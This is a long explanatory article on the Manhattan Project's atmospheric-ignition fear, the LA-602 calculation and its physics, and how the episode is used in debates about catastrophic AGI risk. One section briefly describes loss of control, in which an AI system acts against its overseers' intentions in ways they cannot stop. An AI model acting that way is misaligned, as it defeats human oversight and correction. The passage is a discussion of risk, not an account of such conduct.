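# The Los Alamos atmospheric-ignition assessment and how a state-backed AGI project would judge catastrophic risk

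## What was the fear about the atmosphere, and why is it cited in debates about AGI?

Atmospheric ignition is a hypothetical event in which a nuclear explosion starts a self-sustaining fusion reaction among the nuclei of the air, and the reaction spreads around the Earth. Physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first nuclear weapons, studied the possibility between 1942 and 1946 and concluded that it would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a secret report from the Los Alamos laboratory, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", which most later writers call by its number, LA-602. The report is dated 1946, the year after the project exploded its first bomb.

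The episode is now cited in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers think such a system could end human life. The physicists of the Manhattan Project are one of the few precedents for how the builders of AGI would treat that possibility.

### The project and its people

Fear of a German bomb drove the project. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium nuclei can split. Physicists who had fled Europe for the United States, including Teller, felt they had to warn the American government that Hitler might use the discovery to build a bomb, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010). The US Army began taking over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of them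 building and running the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

A much smaller laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, designed the bomb. Its staff grew from 250 in July 1943 to 2,500 two years later, according to *Designing the bomb*, a popular history from the laboratory. The Army fenced and guarded the whole settlement and put a second fence around the technical buildings. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account that dates from just after the war, describes the arrangement as a bargain. The military would normally have told each scientist only what his own task required. The scientists objected strongly, so the Army let them talk freely inside the fence but cut them off more severely from everyone outside it. The physicists could therefore easily discuss a worry about the atmosphere with each other, but hardly at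 all with anyone outside.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, took charge of bomb design in June 1942 and became scientific director of Los Alamos, under Groves, when it opened the following spring. In the summer of 1942 he still reported to Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Compton's laboratory was developing reactors to make plutonium and then also had overall responsibility for the physics of the bomb, so Oppenheimer went to Compton about the atmosphere. The 2023 film *Oppenheimer* has him discuss it with Albert Einstein instead. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, consider that meeting unlikely because Einstein knew little about nuclear reactions.

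Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist, raised the fear. He was chiefly interested in the "Super", later called the hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission bomb to set off fusion and would be more powerful than the weapon the project was building. He led a group at Los Alamos whose work included the Super, and *Los Alamos Laboratory* records that his division head thought he spent too much time on it. In June 1944 Oppenheimer gave him a separate group to work on the Super.

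That division head was Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany and an authority on the fusion reactions that power the stars. Bethe ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and in 1942 he had made the first calculation of whether the air could burn. Konopinski, a theorist from Indiana University, later made a more thorough one at Teller's request. (Wiescher and Langanke call him Teller's graduate student, which is a slip: he had taken his doctorate at Michigan in 1934.)

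Enrico Fermi was an Italian physicist whose neutron experiments helped lead to the discovery of fission. He built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago, and from September 1944 he led a division at Los Alamos that included Teller's group. He is best known in this story for a joke he made just before the first test explosion in July 1945, when he offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe described the joke in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

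### Fission, fusion and the Coulomb barrier

An atom's nucleus contains positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a uranium-235 nucleus, which has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two roughly equal pieces and releases two or three new neutrons. Each of these can split another nucleus. In a large enough lump of uranium, the splitting multiplies until the lump blows itself apart a fraction of a microsecond later. One fission releases about 170 MeV (million electron volts, a unit of energy suited to single nuclei). By Hawkins and colleagues' figures, a kilogram of uranium-235 holds as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT.

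Fusion releases energy when light nuclei join, or exchange parts, to form more tightly bound nuclei. Two nuclei must nearly touch for this to happen, but both are positively charged, so they repel each other more strongly as they get closer. Physicists call this obstacle the Coulomb barrier. The nuclear force, which binds protons and neutrons together, overcomes the repulsion only at very short range.

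The barrier had frustrated physicists through the early 1930s. They fired protons and helium nuclei at targets to try to break atoms open, but Gosling notes that even the fast ones hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed talk of useful atomic power as "moonshine". Fermi avoided the barrier by firing neutrons, which have no charge. Because neutrons aren't repelled, fission can proceed in a cold lump of metal. Fusion cannot avoid the barrier, because both nuclei are charged.

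At very high temperatures, some nuclei get close enough to fuse despite the electrical repulsion between them. Temperature measures how fast particles move, and at hundreds of millions of degrees nuclei have lost most or all of their electrons and collide violently. Even if a nucleus has too little energy to clear the repulsive barrier, quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of passing through, and that chance rises steeply with speed.

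Physicists often state such temperatures in MeV too, because ignition depends on the energy of the collisions. A temperature of 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees Celsius. The early estimate for igniting deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that Teller wanted to use in the Super, was about 0.035 MeV, or 400 million degrees.

The likelihood that two nuclei react when they meet depends on which nuclei they are and how fast they are moving. Physicists express this likelihood as a cross section, as if it were the size of a target. *Designing the bomb* explains the idea with a fairground stall where customers throw baseballs at woolly dolls. If each doll presents one square foot to the thrower and only half the direct hits knock it over, its cross section for being knocked down is half a square foot. With ping-pong balls the cross section would be zero, although the doll would be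 the same size. Nuclear cross sections are measured in barns, and one barn is a million-million-million-millionth of a square centimetre. No one had measured the cross section for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei when the first bomb went off.

### Why nitrogen and hydrogen, and what "ignition" means

The plan for the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, was to explode a fission bomb beside a vessel of deuterium and let the heat ignite the deuterium. At Berkeley in 1942, Teller asked whether, if that would work, the heat could also ignite the air. As Bethe remembered it, Teller was thinking of a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei collide and turn into oxygen and carbon.

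Nitrogen was the obvious concern because it makes up nearly four fifths of the air and its nucleus breaks apart more easily than that of oxygen, the next most common gas. The most energetic reaction between two nitrogen nuclei produces magnesium and helium and releases 17.7 MeV. That is a tenth of the energy from a fission, but two nitrogen nuclei weigh only about an eighth as much as a uranium nucleus, so the air would release nearly as much energy per kilogram as the uranium in the bomb.

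The Coulomb barrier, the electrical repulsion between nuclei, protects the atmosphere from ignition. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and a deuterium nucleus has one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance.

The scientists worried about hydrogen because its nucleus has a single proton, so a nitrogen nucleus repels it only a seventh as strongly as it repels another nitrogen nucleus. Dry air contains almost no hydrogen, but water vapour contains it, and Wiescher and Langanke list fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour as the second possibility the scientists considered. Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world* also describes a worry about the hydrogen in the oceans.

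The fear was that a bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would sustain itself and spread through the atmosphere. A hot enough explosion would fuse some nitrogen, but that alone would only make the explosion slightly bigger. For the atmosphere to ignite, fusion in each newly heated layer of air would have to supply energy faster than the layer lost it, so that the layer stayed hot and heated the next one. Otherwise the reaction would die out however violently it began, as a wet log charred by a blowtorch goes out when the torch moves away.

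A fission chain reaction spreads by neutrons, and it stops when the uranium flies apart and too many neutrons escape. A fusion reaction of the kind Teller imagined would spread by heat, much as an ordinary fire does, and could continue as long as there was fuel. LA-602 therefore compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air radiates energy away.

### Why the episode comes up in debates about AGI

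People make this comparison because they fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in a way they cannot stop or reverse. The comparison is closest for a state-backed AGI project, an effort to build AGI that one or more governments fund and direct. The Manhattan Project is the usual model for such an effort, among both supporters and opponents. In their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors urged the United States not to pursue a Manhattan-style project (The Week, *The artificial general intelligence dilemma*, 2025).

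AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* finds five cases in which researchers asked themselves that question. At Los Alamos, as in AI today, some of those who raised the alarm were building the thing they feared. The Los Alamos scientists could not use a test to find out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because ignition would have killed everyone. They relied on calculations instead and went ahead, and the public heard nothing of the question until years later.

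*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a similar problem for AI. Unless researchers are already confident that an AI system would not cause human extinction, they should not test this by experiment. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. That leaves theory, but while Bethe could draw on well-developed nuclear physics, AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, as AI Impacts points out. Their estimates, known as p(doom), are best guesses, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

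People who cite Los Alamos draw opposite lessons from it. Some find the project reassuring because they think its safeguards worked. In their account, a physicist thought of a terrible possibility and told his colleagues, the question went up to their superior, and some of the most capable theorists alive worked out the correct answer. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay, similarly says that the scientists calculated that ignition would not happen and mostly stopped worrying. Bethe himself called the idea "absolute nonsense" and told Horgan that his one worry at the first test was that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might fail and make the bomb fizzle. Hawkins and colleagues likewise wrote that "science and common sense" ruled ignition out.

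Others see the episode as a few people gambling with everyone's life. Jason Matheny told the story as a warning when he directed CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and commented, "We should do better." He believed that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible only after the test. Bethe's account contradicts this, as does the official history, which places careful study of the problem early in the project. Matheny's advice to assess such risks beforehand does not depend on the mistake. *No Manhattan Project AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, blames wartime secrecy for suppressing the scientists' dissent and the race with Germany for giving them a reason to carry on.

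The historical and technical part of this dispute is about how good the calculations were and how much reason anyone still had for doubt in July 1945. Even if the calculations had been perfect, people could still disagree about whether a handful of physicists and officials had the right to accept any chance of ending human life, however small, on behalf of people who did not know the question existed. If they did not have that right, it is unclear whom a secret project could have asked.

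## What did the scientists do about the fear, and when?

Most of the people who told this story did so from memory, more than ten years later and in some cases nearly fifty. Compton published his version in a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Bethe gave his to Horgan in 1991. Robert Serber, a theorist in Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley, added his in notes to *The Los Alamos Primer*, his April 1943 introductory lectures to the laboratory's staff. The annotated edition came out in 1992, according to Physics Today's *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*.

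Two texts were written much closer to the events. James Conant, the president of Harvard and an adviser to Groves, wrote *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* on 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic explosion. David Hawkins signed the preface to the wartime volume of the official Los Alamos history on 6 August 1946. Together with some minutes and memoranda from the war, these texts settle most of the disagreements about dates but leave more doubt about who had calculated what before the test.

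### An omission in the plans for the Super

The fear came out of early work on the hydrogen bomb. Walking back from lunch at Columbia University, Fermi asked Teller whether a fission bomb could set off deuterium. *Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick 1999), a doctoral thesis on the early hydrogen-bomb project, dates the conversation to 1941, while Hawkins dated it to early 1942. Teller did some calculations and decided that the idea would not work. Soon afterwards he arrived at Compton's laboratory in Chicago, where he and Konopinski had no assigned work for the first few days, and he asked Konopinski to help him prove this properly. Instead, they persuaded themselves that it would work. By about 1 July 1942, when they were on their way to California, they "even thought we knew precisely how to do it", Teller recalled.

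Hawkins explains in *Technical Review to August 1944*, a later part of the official history, that Teller's first rough calculations ignored radiation, which drains energy from hot matter faster as the temperature rises. Because they left out that loss, the calculations implied that a fission bomb would easily ignite deuterium, and also the light elements in the Earth's crust. Hawkins does not mention the air at this point, so the fear may have begun with the ground.

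Oppenheimer's meeting at Berkeley opened in late June. Hawkins and colleagues list nine physicists who attended: Oppenheimer, John Van Vleck, Serber, Teller, Konopinski, Stanley Frankel, Bethe, Eldred Nelson and Felix Bloch. They don't list Compton or Fermi. The group had met to discuss the fission bomb, but Serber, Frankel and Nelson seemed to have that work under control, and after about two days Teller introduced the Super, which then took up much of the discussion. Serber told Fitzpatrick that Teller would come in every morning with a bright idea and Bethe would prove overnight that it was "cockeyed".

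Teller asked his question about the air sometime in these weeks. Bethe remembered only that Teller came to the office "one day" and asked it. Hawkins's summary of the meeting covers the deuterium reaction, shock waves and the damage a bomb might do, which the physicists estimated partly from the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax. He discusses the atmosphere a few pages later, without tying it to any particular day or person.

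### Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan

Oppenheimer took the question to Compton before anyone at Berkeley had answered it to his satisfaction. Compton was on holiday at a lakeside house in Michigan, on what Wiescher and Langanke identify as Otsego Lake, so Oppenheimer telephoned him and then went there by train. Compton met the train and drove Oppenheimer to the lake, where they could talk in private. As Compton recalled it, Oppenheimer explained that light nuclei could release energy by fusing, and that a bomb might start such a reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air.

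Compton was a good person to ask because he was both Oppenheimer's superior and the leading expert on how photons scatter and how very hot gases cool, the part of the problem that Teller had neglected. According to Wiescher and Langanke's summary of *Atomic Quest*, the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. They did not stop the project in the meantime.

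Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943 and describes Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. That date is almost certainly a year too late. Oppenheimer no longer answered to Compton by July 1943, and Bethe also gave the year as 1942. According to Fitzpatrick, Oppenheimer had passed on the news about fusion by July 1942. She also cites a memorandum that records Edwin McMillan, a Berkeley chemist, recalling that Compton called a meeting in Chicago in the week of 19 September 1942 to discuss the Super further, so Compton is very unlikely to have needed Oppenheimer to explain fusion to him in July 1943.

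The trip is not in doubt, because Bethe remembered it independently. Historians depend on Compton's account, written fourteen years later, for what the two men said at the lake. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, finds that account a little odd because Compton at first writes as if Oppenheimer's group had just discovered fusion, which astronomers had been proposing as the source of the Sun's energy since the 1920s. Ball thinks Compton meant the discovery that fusion could power a bomb.

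In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published what she presented as an interview with Compton. It is the source of the story's most quoted details, including a numerical limit on the risk, but it is weak evidence. Ball noticed that many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 book essentially word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. She may have copied the parts that match the book, and nobody has confirmed the details that aren't in it.

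### Bethe's first refutation

Meanwhile, Bethe looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller quickly agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back from seeing Compton.

If that is right, the theorists at Berkeley took the possibility seriously for at most as long as Oppenheimer was away. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tells a faster version, in which Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish". The laboratory traces this anecdote to Serber's book. The hour may be an embellishment, but Serber and Bethe agree that the answer came quickly. However, both had thought the question foolish from the start, and as colleagues they had half a century to hear each other's stories.

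Bethe's second objection concerned heat. Fitzpatrick records that when Bethe reviewed Teller's calculations for the Super, he found that Teller had ignored the inverse Compton effect, in which photons passing through very hot matter take energy from its electrons and carry it away. The effect cools both burning deuterium and burning air, so any correction to the plans for the Super was also relevant to whether the atmosphere could ignite.

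The Super and atmospheric ignition were so closely related that historians have trouble separating them. Fitzpatrick takes Bethe's remark that he "didn't believe in it from the first minute" to be about the Super, but Nautilus quotes nearly the same words from a 1982 interview as being about the burning atmosphere. Nautilus is probably right, because Bethe added that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to go to Michigan.

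Bethe is the best witness to his own calculation but less reliable on other matters. His verdict hardly changed between the mid-1970s, when he wrote to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about it, and 1991. But he got the date of Compton's interview wrong, telling Horgan it was in about 1947 or 1948 when it was in 1959. He described the 1942 calculation from memory and cited no paper, so it is hard to know whether he had worked through the problem in detail or made a quick estimate.

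### Konopinski's calculation at Los Alamos

Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski, whom Bethe called "a very good calculator". Bethe said that Konopinski and a colleague settled the question in "one or two very good papers". He placed this work at Los Alamos but did not give a year.

Judging by the laboratory's records, Konopinski could have done it during the nearly two years before the test, when atmospheric ignition was an obvious side problem to his main work. Theoretical work on the Super at Los Alamos began in earnest only in the autumn of 1943, and it had a low priority. That September the Governing Board, which managed the laboratory's programme, recommended that no more than one person work on the subject full time, and suggested Teller, Konopinski or Nicholas Metropolis. Teller's group nevertheless spent perhaps half its time that winter on the Super, when it was supposed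 to be calculating how explosives would compress the core of the plutonium bomb. Konopinski stayed with Teller when the group became independent, and he was still working on the deuterium reactions in the spring of 1945.

Hawkins gives the most specific account of what the scientists had calculated. He writes that "in the early period of the project" they gave "the most careful attention" to the possibility of igniting the air or the earth's crust. They assumed that only the most energetic nitrogen reaction would occur, and that it would occur as readily as theory allowed. At a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction still fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. The passage is in his review of what was known at the time of the April 1943 conferences, when the laboratory briefed its new staff and Fermi came as a consultant.

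If Hawkins dated this correctly, the physicists had a numerical argument two years before the test, and it already had LA-602's main feature, assuming the worst wherever they were uncertain. But he was writing in 1946, the year of LA-602, and he doesn't say who made the calculation or in which month. He could have attached figures from the newer work to the earlier discussion. The history's editors warned that no one had verified its contents, and Hawkins doesn't name any of the nine from Berkeley among the colleagues he thanks for their help.

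Hawkins had called ignition an impossibility in the official history, but he later told the writer Daniel Ellsberg that before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki the scientists never confirmed by theoretical calculation that the chance was zero. The two statements are not quite contradictory, because a calculation can show a wide margin of safety without proving that the chance is zero. But they suggest that Hawkins came to think the official wording was too strong.

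The minutes of the Governing Board provide firmer evidence, although they concern deuterium. On 24 February 1944 Teller told the board that he had overlooked inverse Compton cooling in his original calculations for the Super. Bethe may have raised the effect in 1942, but Teller's group had only now realized how large it was. The group had concluded that a fission bomb would probably not ignite pure deuterium, and that they would have to add tritium, a heavier and very rare form of hydrogen.

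Nearly seventeen months before the first test, the theorists already doubted that an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, even in an arrangement designed for that purpose. Deuterium had the lowest ignition temperature of any material the project could readily get, and air is a far worse fuel. The minutes do not show that anyone had drawn the same conclusion about the atmosphere, but a theorist who knew of the result in 1945 had a good reason to be confident that the air would not ignite, a reason Teller had lacked in 1942.

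### How the worry kept coming back

Serber blamed Oppenheimer and Compton for the question still coming up after it had been answered. In his notes to the *Primer*, he recalled that Oppenheimer had mentioned the danger to Compton and that it somehow got into a document that went to Washington. Every so often someone there noticed it and sent the question back down, so it was never "laid to rest". Fitzpatrick, who interviewed Serber in 1996, applies the phrase to the Super, but in his notes Serber was writing about the atmosphere.

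Fitzpatrick traced the route such a question could have taken. Oppenheimer told Compton and the S-1 Committee, a group of senior civilian scientists who oversaw the atomic work. They told Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, and Conant learned of it too. Bush and Conant then described the hydrogen bomb to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and told him that some theorists thought it "extremely probable" that a fission bomb could start a reaction which had never taken place on Earth.

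Fitzpatrick's narrative seems to place this memorandum in September 1942, just after the Berkeley meeting, but her footnote, which is the safer guide, dates it 30 September 1944. The passage she quotes is about the weapon and does not mention the air. It shows that Bush and Conant were still giving Stimson the optimistic view two years after Berkeley, and some months after Teller had admitted his trouble with deuterium. A warning about the atmosphere could have persisted in the same way, although this memorandum doesn't prove that one did.

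According to Bethe, Compton saw neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's much better one, so the fear "was still spooking in his mind" after the war. Compton worked in Chicago, not at Los Alamos, so even a senior scientist who had heard about the danger in 1942 might never learn why his colleagues had stopped worrying about it.

Compton's book and Buck's article carried the story to the public. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, retold Buck's version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe later replied that there was "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. For years readers had no means of checking who was right, because the government kept LA-602 secret until the 1970s. (Nautilus gives 1973 as the year of its release, Wiescher and Langanke 1979.)

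The government also remained interested in the question. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure, among other things, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the numbers.

### Trinity, 16 July 1945

By the time of Trinity, the first test, scientists were joking about burning the atmosphere. Bethe said that Fermi offered his bets "just to relieve the tension", and thought that a few people might have accepted. Conant's notes support Bethe's account that the talk was a joke. They mention that someone had "jokingly referred to" the idea a few minutes before the explosion, though they do not name Fermi or describe a bet.

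Separately, the scientists ran a betting pool on the power of the bomb. *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012), a transcript of Conant's notes annotated by a historian of nuclear weapons, lists the entries. Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 and Teller 45,000, while Norman Ramsey chose zero. The physicist I. I. Rabi, who arrived late, won with the only number left, 18,000. The spread shows how uncertain the builders still were about the yield, even on the last night. If Bethe was right, no yield in that range could have ignited the atmosphere.

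At 5:30 in the morning Conant was lying on a tarpaulin about ten miles from the bomb, facing away from it. He had expected a quick flash, but a white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. In his notes he compared the light to "the end of the world" and wrote that he had at once thought the test had gone wrong and the bomb had set off the "thermal nuclear transformation of the atmosphere". When he rolled over and looked through his dark glass, he saw a fireball that was already changing shape.

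Conant's account is very good evidence of what he felt at Trinity, because he wrote it in private the next afternoon. Archivists withheld it from the microfilmed files until his biographer James Hershberg gained access to it. Parts of the handwriting are illegible, but the sentence about the atmosphere is clear.

Conant's account is more limited as evidence about the calculations. Wellerstein comments that the project had never taken the danger as seriously as later writers supposed, and that it is not surprising if Conant thought of it again at such a moment. Conant's phrase "once discussed as a possibility" also suggests that he considered it an old question. Still, he was one of the most senior people in the project and had heard that the theorists had ruled the disaster out, yet for a second or so he believed it was happening.

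Fermi's view is harder to establish. Jason Matheny wrote in a letter about Trinity, published by CSET, that "by one account", which he does not identify, Fermi put the probability of ignition as high as 10%. Bethe, however, told Horgan that Fermi "of course, didn't believe that this was possible". Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice*, as quoted in an article by the British peace group CND Salisbury (2025), that Fermi judged ignition unlikely but worried that some undiscovered phenomenon might appear at such extreme heat. Ellsberg wrote that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible.

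The intermediate version is the most plausible. It describes a natural attitude for an experimenter who respected the calculation but knew that no one had ever produced such conditions, and Bethe could easily have remembered that attitude forty-six years later as plain disbelief. Nothing from the time supports the 10% figure. Someone who was offering bets probably quoted odds, and somebody may later have mistaken them for an estimate, but that is a guess.

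### The written report

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller issued LA-602 in 1946, at least eight months after the Trinity test. The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences dates the report to April, while other catalogues give August. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) says Teller and Konopinski announced their findings in this report six months before Trinity, which would mean January 1945. This mistake makes the procedure look more orderly than it was, as if a study was commissioned, its findings were written up and the bomb was then tested. Nautilus gives a similar impression by describing the report in the middle of the wartime story without dating it.

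Matheny makes the opposite mistake in believing that the calculations came only after the test, which he may have inferred from the date on the report. Bethe and Serber both remembered an answer in 1942, and Bethe insisted it was "absolutely clear" before the test. Conant's notes prove at least that people had discussed the danger by then. If nobody had calculated anything, then Bethe, Serber and Hawkins were all wrong about the order of events, and Teller's group spent two years studying how hot matter loses energy without applying any of it to the question that had first alarmed them.

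Matheny is closer to the truth about the paperwork. The only full written argument available today is LA-602, from 1946, and Bethe's "one or two" papers may include an earlier draft or may just be that report. Nobody has shown how much of LA-602 Konopinski had worked out by July 1945. By then the physicists certainly had Bethe's reasoning, and very probably a numerical margin of the kind Hawkins describes. It is not known whether they also had the report's treatment of hotter and larger volumes of air.

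The delay arose because the fission bomb took priority over work on the Super during the war, and Oppenheimer's staff had little time to write up a danger they had already dismissed. Fitzpatrick describes how, in the months after Japan surrendered, the remaining theorists had more time and went back to the hydrogen bomb. They were now thinking about explosions far larger than Trinity, which gave them a new reason to ask what such a bomb would do to the air.

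## How does the calculation in LA-602 rule out ignition?

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy by radiation, at temperatures far beyond anything their bombs could produce. The loss was always larger. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". When it is above 1, hot air cools, and if it is above 1 at every temperature, air has no ignition point.

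Asking the question this way meant that the three physicists did not need to know much about bombs. The safety factor depends on how air behaves once it is hot, regardless of what heated it. They considered the bomb's size only after finding that the factor came uncomfortably close to 1 at the highest temperatures.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller lacked some basic facts about nitrogen, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". Their calculation is a bounding argument, which shows that ignition does not follow even when every uncertainty is resolved in the direction of danger. Its numbers are not best estimates, and most are deliberately too pessimistic.

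### The energy that fusion would supply

Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The reaction that releases the most energy merges them into a single silicon nucleus and gives off the surplus energy as a gamma ray. The three physicists set this reaction aside because such mergers are rare and the gamma ray would escape without heating the air. Wiescher and Langanke explain that a collision would usually rearrange the protons and neutrons into one light fragment and one heavy one. LA-602 assumes that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV, the energy released when the fragments are magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), although reactions that produce other fragments release less.

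Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measured cross section, so they used the size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, and assumed that every contact caused a reaction, although some nuclei that touch will bounce apart. In their simplest version, they used 2 barns at all energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion between the nuclei.

LA-602 also assumes at first that the products of each reaction deposit all their energy where it occurs. In reality, a fast alpha particle would carry some of that energy out of the hot region into cold air.

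With these assumptions the gain takes one line of arithmetic:

gain per nucleus = ½ × nuclei per cubic centimetre × cross section × average relative speed × 17.7 MeV

The factor of one half divides the energy of each reaction between two nuclei. Ordinary air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. Their speed rises with the square root of the temperature, so each nucleus gains about 0.42 × 10⁶ × √T MeV per second, where T is the temperature in MeV.

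At a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 19,000 kilometres per second, some 6% of the speed of light. With a reaction cross-section of 2 barns, each nucleus would react at a rate of about 150,000 per second, so it would last only about seven millionths of a second on average. Each reaction releases 17.7 MeV, or 8.85 MeV per nucleus, so the energy gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

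### Putting the Coulomb barrier back

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller repeated the calculation with a more realistic cross section. The barrier between two nitrogen nuclei is about 8.5 MeV high. Above that energy they kept the cross section at 2 barns. Below it they reduced the cross section in line with the chance of tunnelling through the barrier, using a formula that the physicist George Gamow had published in 1928.

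Two nitrogen nuclei that meet with half the energy of the barrier have roughly one chance in 100,000 of getting through it. In a hot gas, however, some nuclei move much faster than average and do most of the fusing, so the three physicists had to average the cross section over the whole spread of speeds. Wiescher and Langanke trace this method to work on how stars burn that Teller, one of the three, did with Gamow in 1938.

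The Coulomb barrier makes ignition very implausible at ordinary bomb temperatures. Even at 1 MeV, far hotter than any bomb could make the air, it cuts the gain more than a hundredfold. At 10 MeV it offers almost no protection, because most collisions that matter have enough energy to clear it. The two versions of the calculation therefore agree at the temperatures where the margin is thinnest, so the safety of the atmosphere there doesn't depend on Gamow's formula.

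### Hydrogen and the products of fusion

The other main gases in the air have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and would yield comparatively little energy. But a bomb exploded over the ocean could raise large clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered what would happen if large numbers of protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, collided with nitrogen.

LA-602 identifies only two reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen that release enough energy to matter. One of them needs nitrogen-15, a heavier isotope that makes up less than 0.4% of natural nitrogen. For protons striking nitrogen, the paper estimates a geometric cross section of about 1 barn, half the figure it uses for two nitrogen nuclei. It also draws on indirect evidence from measurements of neutrons reacting with nitrogen, where the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn even at its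 peaks. Protons should behave much like neutrons of the same energy once they are fast enough to overcome the repulsion from the nucleus. LA-602 concludes that hydrogen could not add significantly to the energy already attributed to nitrogen.

A subtler danger was that one fusion might directly cause another. The protons, neutrons and alpha particles from a reaction start with far more energy than the surrounding nuclei, and they might react with other nitrogen nuclei before they slow down. If each reaction caused more than one further reaction, the air could burn in a chain reaction, as uranium does. But these secondary reactions would release no more energy than the proton reactions, and the measured cross sections were again small, at most about an eighth of a barn for both neutrons and alpha particles.

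This part of the argument had better support than the rest because it used experiments. It is a less tidy bound, however, because the physicists added no separate allowance to the gain for hydrogen and secondary reactions. They judged that the 2-barn cross-section was exaggerated enough to cover both.

### The energy that air would radiate away

At these temperatures the air is a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons, with seven electrons for every nitrogen nucleus. When an electron passes a nucleus, the nucleus's charge bends its path, and the electron gives off X-rays. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Nitrogen's seven protons make it hard to fuse, and they also make it hard to keep hot, because the strength of bremsstrahlung rises with the square of the nuclear charge. An electron therefore loses energy 49 times as fast among nitrogen nuclei as among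 the same number of hydrogen nuclei.

How fast the electrons radiate depends on their own temperature, which is much lower than that of the nuclei because fusion gives its energy to nuclei, and nuclei transfer energy efficiently only to particles of similar mass. A nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times as heavy as an electron, so it loses less than 0.02% of its energy even in a head-on collision with an electron at rest.

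The electrons warm up until they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it, and LA-602 calculates the electron temperature from this balance. With the nuclei at 10 MeV, the electrons reach only a few tenths of an MeV. This temperature difference makes ignition more likely, because cooler electrons radiate less and the nuclei keep more of their heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the difference as large as they reasonably could by assuming that all the fusion energy went first to the nuclei and only then passed to the electrons.

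LA-602 treats the X-rays as lost because air is highly transparent to them. This is consistent with Wiescher and Langanke's description of the Trinity fireball, which was opaque 16 thousandths of a second after the explosion and trapped its own heat. By their account, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and the radiation from such air is much softer and easier to absorb than X-rays from air at billions of degrees.

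LA-602 also rules out ignition if the air traps the radiation. Trapped X-rays build up until they are in balance with the hot matter, which takes an enormous amount of energy at high temperatures. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused, it would release about 3.5 × 10²⁰ MeV. Even if none of that energy escaped, sharing it with the trapped radiation would hold the air at only about 16 million degrees. That is thousands of times cooler than a temperature of 10 MeV and far too cool for nitrogen to fuse at any useful rate.

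### How large the margin was

LA-602 plots the energy gain and loss on one graph. With Gamow's formula, the loss far exceeds the gain at low temperatures. The safety factor, which is the ratio of loss to gain, then falls quickly as the air gets hotter and reaches its minimum of about 1.6 near 10 MeV. The physicists called this decline the "only disquieting feature" of their result.

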